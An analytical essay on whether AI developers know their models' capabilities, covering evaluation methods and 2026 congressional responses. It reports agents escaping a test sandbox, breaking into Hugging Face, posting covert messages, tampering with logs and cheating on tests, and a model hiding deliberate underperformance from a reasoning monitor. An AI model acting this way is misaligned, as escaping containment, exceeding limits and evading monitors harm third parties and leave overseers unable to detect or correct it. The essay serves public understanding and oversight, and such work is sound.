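# Do AI companies know what their products can do? Lawmakers' concerns and the evidence

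## What it means to know what an AI system can do

General-purpose AI systems are computer programs that can do many kinds of work, such as writing text and software, answering questions, producing images and operating other programs. The best known are ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Almost a billion people use these systems, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research survey that more than 100 independent experts published in February 2026. Lawmakers in the United States and elsewhere accuse the companies behind these systems of releasing them without knowing what they can do. The companies answer that they test heavily and publish the results. The two sides disagree partly about facts, but much of the disagreement comes from the word "know", because a company can know one thing about a system and not know another.

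### How a model gets its abilities

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and outputs a probability for each word that might follow. These probabilities depend on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, most of which are called weights, and nobody sets them by hand. In the first and most expensive stage, pretraining, the developer runs enormous amounts of text through the model one word at a time. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to give the actual next word a higher probability in similar contexts. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (Bowman, 2023) compares this process to autocomplete. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

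This produces a model that continues text. It is not yet very useful, because when given an instruction it tends to continue writing the instruction rather than follow it. Developers therefore train it further by giving it good answers to imitate and by using reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm strengthens behaviour that earned a high score. The scores come from human raters or from automatic checks, such as whether code runs or a sum is right. Developers then build a product around the model. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, filters and access to the web. If the surrounding software lets the model use tools over many steps, for example to run code or use websites, the result is an agent.

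Programmers don't write rules for long division or for finding bugs at any point in this process. A company that wants a model that programs better puts more code into the training data and rewards code that works, but nothing in the process specifies what else the model will learn. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020, could do arithmetic although nobody had trained it specifically on arithmetic. Bowman adds that its ability to learn a new task from a handful of examples seems to have been discovered only after training. Researchers took several more months of public use to notice that it solved harder problems when a prompt told it to write out its reasoning.

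Models still get better at tasks that nobody explicitly trained them to do. In November 2026, Hindustan Times reported in *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* that Claude Fable 5.2 had become much better at controlling robots, including on tasks of this kind. It scored 64.9% on a test with a simulated two-armed robot, compared with 27.6% for its predecessor. Developers can forecast some of this improvement, though how much is disputed. Someone still has to run the model on a task to know whether it can do the task.

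### Four things to know about one system

A coding agent, for example, is a model with access to a company's source code. It reads files, edits them and runs tests, continuing until the job is done. One might want to know at least four things about it.

An AI system's capabilities are what it can do under at least some conditions, whether or not it usually does it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model succeeded in 39 of 40 attempts at cutting loading times across every page of a web application. The previous model, Opus 5, made smaller improvements and changed the application's behaviour. Anthropic chose the task and reported the figures itself, but they still demonstrate that the capability exists, because even one success would be enough to show that.

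An agent's propensity is different from its capability. When a test keeps failing, an agent can fix the bug, stop and ask for help, or delete the test. Its propensity is which of these it tends to do when nobody has specifically asked for it. Anthropic reports, based on an automated audit across thousands of simulated scenarios, that Opus 5.5 is much less likely than recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse or to exceed the limits it was given. The results in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the same model are more mixed. When the company compared models as agents, without the extra safeguards it applies in production, Opus 5.5 gave the most help with security tasks that were harmless or had both good and bad uses, but it also refused malicious requests least often.

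Capability and propensity, a system's tendency to behave in a certain way, can be modelled with different curves. Exam designers often model the chance of a correct answer with an S-shaped curve, σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty, a sets the curve's steepness, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). On this curve, more ability never lowers the chance of success. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, argue that too much of a tendency can lower it, as can too little. They multiply a rising curve by a falling one, σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ)), and rescale the result so that its peak is 1. Here θ is the strength of the tendency, and success is likely only between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. For example, suppose a system must choose between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500.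 The middle option is worth most on average ($15), so a system that is too cautious or too reckless will choose wrongly even if it can calculate the averages.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues then used prompts to push six families of language models towards one extreme or the other, and found that ability and tendency together predicted performance better than either alone. A tendency induced by prompting may not be much like one learned in training, so I would not rely too heavily on the result.

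The measuring tools are also new. In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) released test items for 28 propensities. Each item has an intended range on a seven-level scale of tendency, and a system whose tendency falls within that range should answer correctly. A language model judged 8,374 of the items without seeing their intended ranges. Its answer matched the intended range exactly for 30.5% of them and came within one level at both ends for 83.2%.

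Knowing what a system can do can also mean knowing its mechanism, the internal computation that produces the behaviour. A score of 39 out of 40 does not show how the model found the slow code, or why one attempt failed. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output, because a model spreads information across its whole network. The methods for looking inside a model rest on large simplifying assumptions and can give misleading results. Much engineering works without this kind of knowledge. The lack of it matters most when someone wants a guarantee, because tests cover only the cases somebody tried, and understanding the mechanism might support conclusions about the rest.

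The last thing to know about a system is what effects it has in use. The agent may bring a shop more customers by making its web pages faster, or its edits may contain a security hole that a tired reviewer approves. Both outcomes depend on more than the model. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of copywriting, which is helpful when a company uses it for internal messages and harmful when a propagandist uses it to spread disinformation. The developer cannot see that context while it is building the model.

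A company can know one of these without knowing the others. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) reported that the model misbehaved less often than its predecessor and was much weaker at cybersecurity tasks than the company's current Opus models. The first claim concerns propensity and the second concerns capability, and either could have turned out differently. The complaint that "they don't even know how it works" is largely true of mechanism, but it does not show that a company is ignorant of what its model can do. Similarly, a table of benchmark scores does not answer a question about how a company's agent behaves.

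### Who can see what

Three kinds of company may be involved in getting an AI product to its users. A model developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, trains the model. A product developer uses its own model or another company's to build a product, such as a customer-service chatbot. A business then deploys the product, as when an airline puts the chatbot on its website.

The developer of a model knows it far better than anyone else. It knows what data went into training, what safety problems came up during development and how the model did on internal tests. It often has more capable systems in-house than any it sells, and it can study how people use its own services. But it mostly cannot see what happens after a user receives an answer, and if it has published the weights for anyone to download, it may not see how the model is used at all.

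The product developer knows which instructions, tools and filters it has added, and can read its own product's logs. It has to rely on what the model developer says about the training and the unpublished tests. But connecting the model to a new tool can give it abilities that the model developer never tested. The airline sees the outcome, such as a mistaken refund, but usually cannot tell whether the model, the product or its own settings caused the mistake.

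One company can fill more than one of these roles, and one model can be used in more than one product. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to general users, while Mythos is available only to organisations that Anthropic has verified. If Fable refuses to write an exploit, that is evidence about its safeguards, not evidence that the underlying model lacks the skill.

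### How developers test, and what they publish

A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability or because the tester asked badly. Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's best performance through prompts, tools or further training. Anderljung and colleagues list some techniques that unlocked abilities in models already on the market: adding "Let's think step by step" to a question, supplying a calculator or a search engine, and training the model further on examples of the task. Results also depend on the harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions during a test. The same model can score very differently in two different harnesses.

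Refusals can also hide what a model is able to do. To find out how well Opus 5.5 could plan and run a covert influence campaign, Anthropic tested a variant with reduced safety training, which did better than Opus 5 and slightly worse than Mythos 5.1. A tester with access only to the public version might have measured its willingness to help rather than its ability. A capability test therefore shows the least a model can do, and researchers use elicitation studies to estimate how much more it can do.

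A third-party evaluation is testing by a body other than the developer. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, and Frontier Design, another evaluator, tested Opus 5.5 before its release. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, also tested Fable 5.2 before its release. Outside evaluators have less reason than the developer to judge the product favourably, but they depend on the developer for access. If they find no problems, that does not show that the risk is low, especially if they had little access or few resources.

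Much of this appears in a system card, the report a developer publishes with a model on its tests, risks and safeguards. For frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, the card often also states whether the model has reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the developer has said it will add safeguards. Companies set their own thresholds and define them differently. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold relates to making known chemical or biological weapons, and its higher CB-2 threshold relates to novel ones. The company treats Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, partly because the model had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying for CB-2 in Mythos 5.1.

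A company can treat a model as having crossed a capability threshold without knowing whether it has. In 2025, for example, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice develop a biological weapon.

### How researchers first stated the problem

This concern predates the current political dispute, and people in the AI industry helped to formulate it. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), which had one author at Google and one at OpenAI, pointed out that the limits of early models were easy to know. A model trained on pictures of handwritten digits could do little except classify handwritten digits. Large recent models, by contrast, "often have capabilities that their designers do not initially realize". For example, after the release of a model that linked images and text, users found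 that the pictures they made with it improved markedly if they added "generated by Unreal Engine", a reference to video-game software, to the request. The paper urged large research groups to start scanning their models for abilities that nobody had yet observed. It also warned that after an attempt to remove a dangerous ability, it might be hard to tell whether the ability was gone or merely hidden.

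Two years later, Anderljung and colleagues, 24 authors who included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, named this worry the "Unexpected Capabilities Problem" and made a fuller case for it. They wrote that overall performance improves smoothly as models grow, but that particular skills, such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Farsi, had seemed to appear suddenly. They acknowledged that this was under debate. They also argued that there are too many tasks a model might be good at for anyone to test them all, and that models can gain capabilities after release, as customers train them further, connect them to new tools and discover better prompts. They concluded that regulators should assume the next generation of leading models could be dangerous enough to warrant regulation, without waiting for proof.

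All this describes the models of 2021 to 2023. Anderljung and colleagues thought that the models then in use did not yet appear to have capabilities that posed severe risks to public safety, such as letting a non-expert create new biological or chemical weapons. In September 2026, Anthropic held that Opus 5.5 fell short of the threshold for novel weapons, but that the company should treat it as past the threshold for known weapons.

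## The lawmakers' case that companies release systems they do not understand

Members of Congress began to worry publicly that companies release AI systems they do not understand in the spring of 2023, about six months after ChatGPT appeared. Since then, some have said that the companies do not know what their systems can do, and some that the companies cannot control them. Since the summer of 2026, several have said nearly the opposite of the original charge, that OpenAI knew its agents were misbehaving and carried on.

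### From 2023 to 2025

On 16 May 2023 a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee questioned Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, Christina Montgomery of IBM, and Gary Marcus, a psychologist and AI entrepreneur known for criticising the industry's methods. The official transcript is the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the hearing, opened by playing a synthetic copy of his voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. He then said that companies should have to test their systems, disclose known risks and give independent researchers access.

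Marcus told the senators that current systems are not transparent and that "even their makers don't entirely understand how they work". Critics have repeated versions of this remark ever since. Marcus was talking about the systems' inner workings. He added that nobody could guarantee the systems were safe, but he did not say that the makers did not know what their systems could do.

Marcus's better evidence on that point was a program called Auto-GPT. A month after releasing GPT-4, OpenAI introduced plugins for ChatGPT, and other people soon built Auto-GPT, which had direct access to the internet and could write source code. Marcus expected hard-to-predict security consequences. Altman had just told the senators that OpenAI spent more than six months evaluating GPT-4 before release, but that evaluation could not have covered Auto-GPT because it did not exist yet.

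Blumenthal also asked whether independent laboratories should issue scorecards for AI models, like the nutrition labels on food. Altman called it a great idea. Marcus agreed but saw a technical obstacle. He said the biggest scientific problem is understanding how models generalise, including what they have memorised and what they can do that is new. If a test's questions were already in the training data, a model may score well only because it memorised the answers. Outsiders who do not know what the data contained cannot tell whether this happened, so they have little idea how the model will do on something entirely new. This complaint is much more exact than the line about the makers, and a company could partly address it by disclosing its training data.

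Josh Hawley of Missouri, the senior Republican on the subcommittee, asked whether AI would turn out more like the printing press or the atom bomb, and said he didn't think anyone in the room knew. He was already interested in who would pay for the damage, and *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing* (Office of Senator Hawley, 2023) put company liability in its headline. By September 2023 he and Blumenthal had a joint framework for legislation, which included licences for high-risk development and transparency about the limits of models. At the hearing where they presented it, the law professor Woodrow Hartzog warned them that audits, assessments and certifications were only half measures (Miller, *Transcript*, 2023). He argued that companies turn such checks into box-ticking and that the checks are no substitute for liability.

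Two years later, in September 2025, the two senators took a harsher tone when they introduced a bill to make developers submit information to the Department of Energy before deploying advanced systems. The Office of Senator Hawley's *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025) quotes Blumenthal as saying that AI companies had rushed to market with unsafe products that "often lack basic due diligence and testing".

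Blumenthal was accusing the companies of negligence. He thought they had not tried hard enough to check their systems, which a company can fix by spending more time and money, whereas Marcus thought they could not fully understand them. Blumenthal spoke of AI companies in general and named no product or missing test. I doubt the word "basic" is right for the largest developers, given how many tests they run and publish. The gaps that lawmakers found in 2026 were more specific.

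### The letters of 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share code. The agents had escaped from a test environment that OpenAI had tried to seal off from the internet. Congress began writing letters ten days later.

The first came from Andy Ogles and Delia Ramirez, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the House subcommittee on cybersecurity, who asked OpenAI for a briefing in a letter that the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) published. They were worried that the models had overcome their controls and that OpenAI "seemingly failed to detect and disrupt this activity in real time". They also complicated any demand for more safeguards by pointing out that a model's guardrails can fail to stop an attacker and can stop defenders from using the model to investigate the attack.

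On 10 August, Greg Casar of Texas and 28 other members of the House sent OpenAI 23 questions, many in several parts. The letter, published by the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), is the most thorough version of the charge from anyone in Congress. On capability, the members asked whether OpenAI knew that the model could move to other servers, and when it first learned that its models could get around sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers test them. On propensity, they asked whether OpenAI had anticipated that an agent might hack another company to cheat on a test, and whether it had seen agents cheat on other tests. They also asked why the agent had acquired this objective, a question that perhaps nobody can yet answer in full. They wanted to know how often in the past year a model inside the company had gone beyond its authorised limits and, in their last question, what OpenAI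 still did not know.

The preceding question, the most damaging one, concerned long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work for a long time without human direction. By the members' account, OpenAI acknowledged in February 2026 that it lacked robust evaluations for this ability, nearly a year after promising to develop them. In the same month it released a model that it rated as high risk for cybersecurity, and it left out certain safeguards against misaligned behaviour because, it said, the model lacked long-range autonomy. If this account is right, OpenAI relied on the absence of an ability that it had no good way to measure, and one can think that a mistake without any view about the inner workings of neural networks.

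OpenAI replied on 31 August. Two days later Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient and listed what he thought it had left out, including how many times OpenAI's models had reached the internet without authorisation, how the company had classified the models involved, and whether it had now found every unauthorised action those models took. He also complained that the outside investigators, from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had six days of supervised access and could not look at what happened after 13 July.

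But Casar now had evidence that OpenAI was not simply ignorant. According to his letter, the company's own security systems flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and again on 5 July, and both times the company let the evaluations continue. However, an automatic alert does not mean that a responsible person understood what was going on, and the letter does not show who read the alerts or what they made of them.

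Blumenthal made both kinds of accusation in a single letter on 9 September (Office of Senator Blumenthal, 2026). He asked how OpenAI had failed to notice nearly 20,000 covert messages that its agents had posted on public websites over several weeks. He also asked why it had released a new model, GPT-6 Astra, after acknowledging that the model was "less monitorable" than earlier ones. Better monitoring might have prevented OpenAI's supposed failure to notice the messages. It would not have prevented the release, because OpenAI already knew about the model's weakness and had told the public about it, and Blumenthal had no power to stop the company from going ahead.

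Hawley opened a formal investigation the same day. He sent Altman six pages, which CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident* reports contained 16 detailed questions due by 1 October. He called the decision to continue testing "reckless" because he believed there was evidence that "OpenAI knew that the AI agents were exhibiting rogue behavior". MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) points out that METR's assessment did not establish when OpenAI became aware of the behaviour. Hawley acknowledged that the assessment was limited. He wrote that the auditors could not query the internal model that took part in 95% of the attack activity, and he gave this as one reason for demanding more information.

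A third senator, Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to the information they would need to assess its models. OpenAI told the senators that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report, according to Scripps News.

### The hearing of 30 September 2026

Hawley's subcommittee, which oversees disaster management, held a hearing on "rogue AI" at the end of the month. Altman declined to appear, according to Hawley. The senators heard instead from people who study AI systems or deal with their effects. These witnesses gave reasons for the companies' ignorance that have little to do with how the systems work internally.

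One obstacle to understanding these systems is the volume of their activity. Chris Painter, the president of METR, testified that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a single cybersecurity evaluation, and that roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). An engineer who could understand every message might still never see most of them. Painter said that the speed and number of agents often make detailed human supervision impossible, so companies use AI systems to monitor other AI systems. He said the agents also spent days trying to conceal their cheating, including by interfering with logs.

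Companies may also be losing the ability to follow their models' reasoning, according to Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and someone who reads it can sometimes catch a bad plan early. Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona asked how long it would be before AI systems communicated in a form that people could no longer clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn replied. The year before, researchers studying one OpenAI model had found reasoning that was partly not in English and that people could not fully follow. Hobbhahn knew of no reliable fix. He said one could train another model to translate, but that seemed very brittle. Developers may therefore understand less about how their newest systems reach a decision than they did about earlier ones.

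Andy Kim of New Jersey, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, worried that companies may never publicly report many of the incidents that involve their agents, so lawmakers cannot tell how common such incidents are. His complaint is fair, but it is about disclosure. When a lawmaker says that "nobody knows", the company may know even if Congress doesn't.

### The argument, step by step

No lawmaker has set the case out formally. Put together from what they have said, it goes roughly like this:

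1. Developers cannot explain how their models produce their behaviour.
2. So developers cannot know what their models can do.
3. By releasing a model, a developer exposes the public to whatever the model can do.
4. So someone outside the company must check the model first.

The first premise is largely true, and few people in the field would dispute it.

The second step doesn't follow, because people usually find out what a thing can do by trying it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years, knowing that it relieved pain, before anyone worked out how. Marcus himself asked for safety evaluations like clinical trials, which let researchers learn what a drug does to patients without first understanding why.

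An outside examiner cannot read a model's weights any better than its developer can. If it were impossible to know a model's capabilities without understanding its mechanism, a government laboratory could not discover them either, and there would be no point in sending the model there. Anyone who favours outside testing therefore has to accept that tests can reveal what a model can do even when nobody understands how it works.

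A stronger version of the argument replaces the second step with the weaker claim that a developer who doesn't understand a model's mechanism knows only what its tests have shown. An engineer who has tested a few steel beams can use a theory of steel to calculate what a longer beam will carry. Developers have no comparable theory for predicting from a test how a model will behave with new tools, a different harness or a much longer task, so they have to assume it will behave as it did in the test.

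A model's past behaviour is often a good guide to its future behaviour. A model that has written good Python a thousand times will very probably write good Python tomorrow. But past behaviour is the least reliable guide when the behaviour is rare or the conditions are new. Suppose an agent breaks out of its test environment with probability p on each run, and a developer sees no break-outs in n runs. The chance of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at least 5% when p is no more than about 3/n. The developer therefore cannot rule out a rate of about 3/n with 95% confidence. After 1,000 clean runs, that rate is about 0.3%. If the developer then launches 10,000 agents, as OpenAI did in July, a rate of 0.3% would mean about 30 break-outs.

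Even that calculation is generous, because it assumes that the runs are independent and that the test conditions match the later ones. Agents that share a message board are not independent, because once one finds a way out, it can tell the rest.

This version of the argument fits the record better than the slogan "they don't understand it." It explains why six months of work on GPT-4 could not establish what Auto-GPT would do, and why the lack of a test for long-range autonomy matters so much. It is also more modest, since it is consistent with developers knowing a great deal about their models. The slogan tends to end discussion, but under this version the size of the gap depends on how good the tests are, which can be investigated.

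The third step also needs correcting, because the danger can start before any release. The agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and OpenAI said that the activity came mainly from an internal research model that it did not intend to release to the public. A check just before release would have come too late to prevent the break-in, and might never have taken place. Hobbhahn recommended independent evaluations throughout a model's development, which would address this problem but require far more intrusive inspection.

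Even if developers understood their models completely, there would be good reason for someone outside to check them, because companies have a lot of money at stake in the results of their own tests. Marcus said in 2023 that the companies' preferred plan boiled down to "Trust us", and he asked why anyone should. But outsiders who spend six days on the premises, see only part of the records and cannot query the main model may learn some important things without learning more than the company already knows.

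### Ignorance, loss of control and who pays

In September, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and to pause advanced development until a federal regulator has set safety rules. He said the leaders of the major companies admit that they "do not fully understand the technology and that it is escaping their control". That statement combines two admissions, a lack of understanding and a loss of control. A company could know what a system can do and still fail to control it, or safely contain a system it does not understand, so evidence of one failing is not automatically evidence of the other.

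For most of the autumn, loss of control was the more prominent charge. Hawley said his investigation would also cover "growing allegations of the existential risk of new AI products", according to CyberScoop. In November, Axios reported that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic increasingly feared that their most powerful models could not be released safely. *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026) reports the reactions of four senators. Van Hollen and Brian Schatz of Hawaii said Congress could not wait, and Sanders again called for a pause. Mark Kelly of Arizona asked for independent examiners to be placed inside the companies, and he was the only one of the four to request something that would add to anyone's knowledge.

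The Office of Rep. Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026) calls for better control of AI models. A kill switch is useful only if someone notices that a model needs to be switched off, and Casar and his colleagues complained that OpenAI had failed to detect the Hugging Face attack for several days.

Sanders made his fullest case on the Senate floor on 2 December, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a halt to the development of the company's most advanced models. Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'* quotes him telling his colleagues, "I am not an expert. But I do listen to the experts." He cited the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within a few decades at 10–20%. He also cited Amodei's statement in January that AI systems are "unpredictable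 and difficult to control".

A senator can reasonably rely on experts, but these experts were answering different questions. Hinton's estimate is about the coming decades and the systems that people may build in them. It is not evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic is mistaken about what a present model can do. Amodei's remark comes closer to such evidence, since an unpredictable system will sometimes surprise its maker.

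Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) reports that Sanders also compared AI companies to the makers of dangerous toys and to restaurants that make their customers sick, which he said a health department would shut down. This is a good argument for having inspectors, but it has little to do with whether anyone understands the product. A health department acts because people fell ill, and it would do so even if the restaurant's owners fully understood food chemistry.

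At his hearing in September, Hawley said, "If you break it, you pay for it," and called this a standard doctrine of American law. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports his view that the doctrine should apply to AI developers as it does to any company that makes a faulty product. He did not discuss ignorance as such, but under his rule a company that did not know its agent could break into a bank would have to pay for the damage, just as it would if it had known.

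Whether courts would agree depends on the kind of liability. In a negligence case, the court asks what a reasonably careful company would have foreseen, so a developer could argue in its defense that nobody could have predicted what its model did. Under strict liability, the company pays whether or not it was careless. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the subcommittee that existing law may already cover some of these cases, but that criminal statutes usually require proof of human intent, which is hard to find when an AI agent acts by itself. He urged lawmakers to consider strict liability where agents cause death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure.

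Hawley's approach would spare Congress from having to work out what the companies know by giving them a financial reason to find out for themselves. But liability compensates victims only after the damage, and only if they can trace it to the company and the company can afford to pay. Liability would be no use against the disasters Sanders has in mind. Hawley's approach is also slightly at odds with his own investigation, which depends heavily on what OpenAI knew and when.

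Lawmakers who agree about the danger are also divided over whether to slow down. At the same hearing, Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said that China would not pause if the United States did, and Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, feared falling behind too. Gallego thought China's government, which restricts the internet so severely, was unlikely to let rogue agents operate freely in its economy. Much of this dispute is about what Beijing would do, so knowing more about what American models can do would not settle it.

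Public opinion is a large part of why members of both parties keep returning to the subject. In a September 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, 64% of Americans said that AI has been developing "too fast", WPXI reports. People can hold this view because of jobs, electricity prices, children or fear of extinction, even if they believe that the companies know exactly what they are building. Even a poll that asked directly whether developers understand their systems would mainly measure trust, because hardly any respondents would have seen the tests.

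## The developers' reply that they test, disclose and learn from use

AI companies mostly accept that they cannot explain how their models produce their behaviour. They reply that they can learn what a model does by testing it, that they publish the results, including embarrassing ones, and that they hold models back when the results worry them. OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 is a good test of these claims, because the company documented it at length and Astra was the first model to reach OpenAI's "Critical" level of danger in cybersecurity.

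### What the companies concede

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei admitted that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work" and that people outside the field were right to be concerned. When a model summarises a financial document, he explained, nobody knows precisely why it chooses one word over another, or why it sometimes makes a mistake despite usually being accurate.

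He also described what researchers do understand. A single unit in a language model usually responds to many unrelated words and ideas, because the model stores more concepts than it has units. Researchers can partly separate these concepts with a sparse autoencoder, which looks for combinations of units that each represent one concept. Anthropic found over 30 million such combinations in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. Amodei thought that even a small model might hold a billion or more concepts, so the company had found perhaps 3% of them. Researchers had also traced a few chains of steps by hand. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activates "Texas" and then "Austin". Amodei expected millions of these chains to exist.

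Amodei also wrote that because researchers do not understand models' insides, they cannot meaningfully predict harmful behaviour that nobody intended, and so they struggle to rule it out. On his account, developers are unsure about some of what a model does, particularly how it tends to behave, as well as how it works. That makes it harder to answer lawmakers with "we don't know how it works, but we know what it does".

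Senator Sanders's summary is that the companies' leaders admit they do not fully understand the technology and that it is escaping their control. The first claim is fair to Amodei, and if anything milder than what he wrote, but the second is not. In the 2025 essay he said that no unexpected behaviour had yet risen to a major level of concern. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes loss of control as a danger whose size depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it and whether they will hold it back. Sanders could point to OpenAI's agents, which escaped a test environment in July, but their escape is not an admission by Amodei.

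### How OpenAI assessed GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards "sufficiently" minimise the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches Critical also needs such safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI's leaders, recommends the safeguards.

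In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It had reached this conclusion only the night before, based on expert assessments and on tests from the previous few days. It paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began to monitor every use of the model as an agent. OpenAI sensibly treated its uncertainty as a reason to act, but it was learning about this ability from a model it had already built.

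The first test, ExploitBench, contains 41 known flaws in V8, a program that runs the code in web pages. The model receives the faulty source code and the patch that fixed it, and must turn the flaw into an attack. A grader checks for 16 signs of progress, from reaching the faulty code to running code of the attacker's choice. Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that memory may have inflated the score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw but broke in using a different published flaw that it recalled.

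OpenAI therefore built a second version from 20 serious flaws in V8 that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had known about. Experts also had it attack a well-defended browser and a well-defended operating system. It escaped the browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer, and it went from an ordinary user's rights to full control of the operating system. On 1 September, 25 days after the first warning, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared the model Critical.

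This is about as good as evidence of a capability gets, because an attack on a browser works or it doesn't.

It is much harder to show that a model lacks an ability, and OpenAI's case is weaker there. The company treats Astra as High in biology, meaning that it might help a novice create a known threat, but not as Critical, which would mean, for example, that it could help an expert create a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI bases its decision not to treat Astra as Critical on four tests of related skills, such as predicting how small changes to a protein affect its function. Astra fell short on all four. It scored 0.40 on the protein test, below the threshold of 0.60 that OpenAI had set after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. OpenAI admits that it is difficult to know where to set the threshold for three of the four tests. It also calls its results a lower bound, so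 the low scores are some evidence that Astra lacks the dangerous skill but cannot establish it.

Refusals make it harder to judge even whether Astra reached the lower threshold. On a 60-question test of practical laboratory know-how, Astra scored 63%, well below the experts' 80%. When OpenAI counted every refusal or deliberately limited answer as correct, the score rose to 90%. The difference is 16 questions, and these results do not show how many of them Astra could have answered. OpenAI took the cautious approach and relied on the higher score.

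Outside groups also tested the model. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, had access to a version without the usual refusals. The pre-release Astra scored 57.8% on one of SecureBio's biology benchmarks, the highest score the group had seen, and about the same as Sol on another. Britain's AI Security Institute studied how well people could monitor the model's reasoning, but it had limited time and could not complete its tests of Astra as an agent.

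### What Astra tends to do

OpenAI's most reassuring claims are about what its models tend to do. For one test, it took the hardest tasks from the evaluation its agents were running when they attacked Hugging Face, and added tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. A version of Sol without the safeguards customers' versions have went for those targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

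The AI Security Institute's results were less reassuring. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* reports that in a minority of cases Astra still went beyond its task, even when the instructions made the limits explicit. Some of these cases involved simulated supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software it relies on. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) puts the rate at 29.2% of runs with OpenAI's cybersecurity filters switched off, against 6.3% for Sol. Some of that gap may reflect skill, since a weaker model that tries the same attack will complete it less often. Even so, the figures count against a simple claim that Astra behaves better than Sol.

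Astra may also behave well in some tests because it can tell that they are tests. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, mostly accepts OpenAI's main claims but suggests that some of the improved behaviour could be a warning sign. Six days after release, OpenAI amended the system card to add that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

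Astra is also harder to monitor than earlier models, a weakness that Senator Blumenthal asked about. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test on purpose and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor reading the model's chain of thought, its written-out reasoning, caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI saw no such concealment when it only told Astra about the monitor. But it concluded that if Astra did try to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

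OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this, and for putting the loss of monitorability among the main points of its *Safety overview* (2026) on release day. The disclosure also shows that OpenAI released Astra knowing that one of its main ways of checking on the model had become less dependable.

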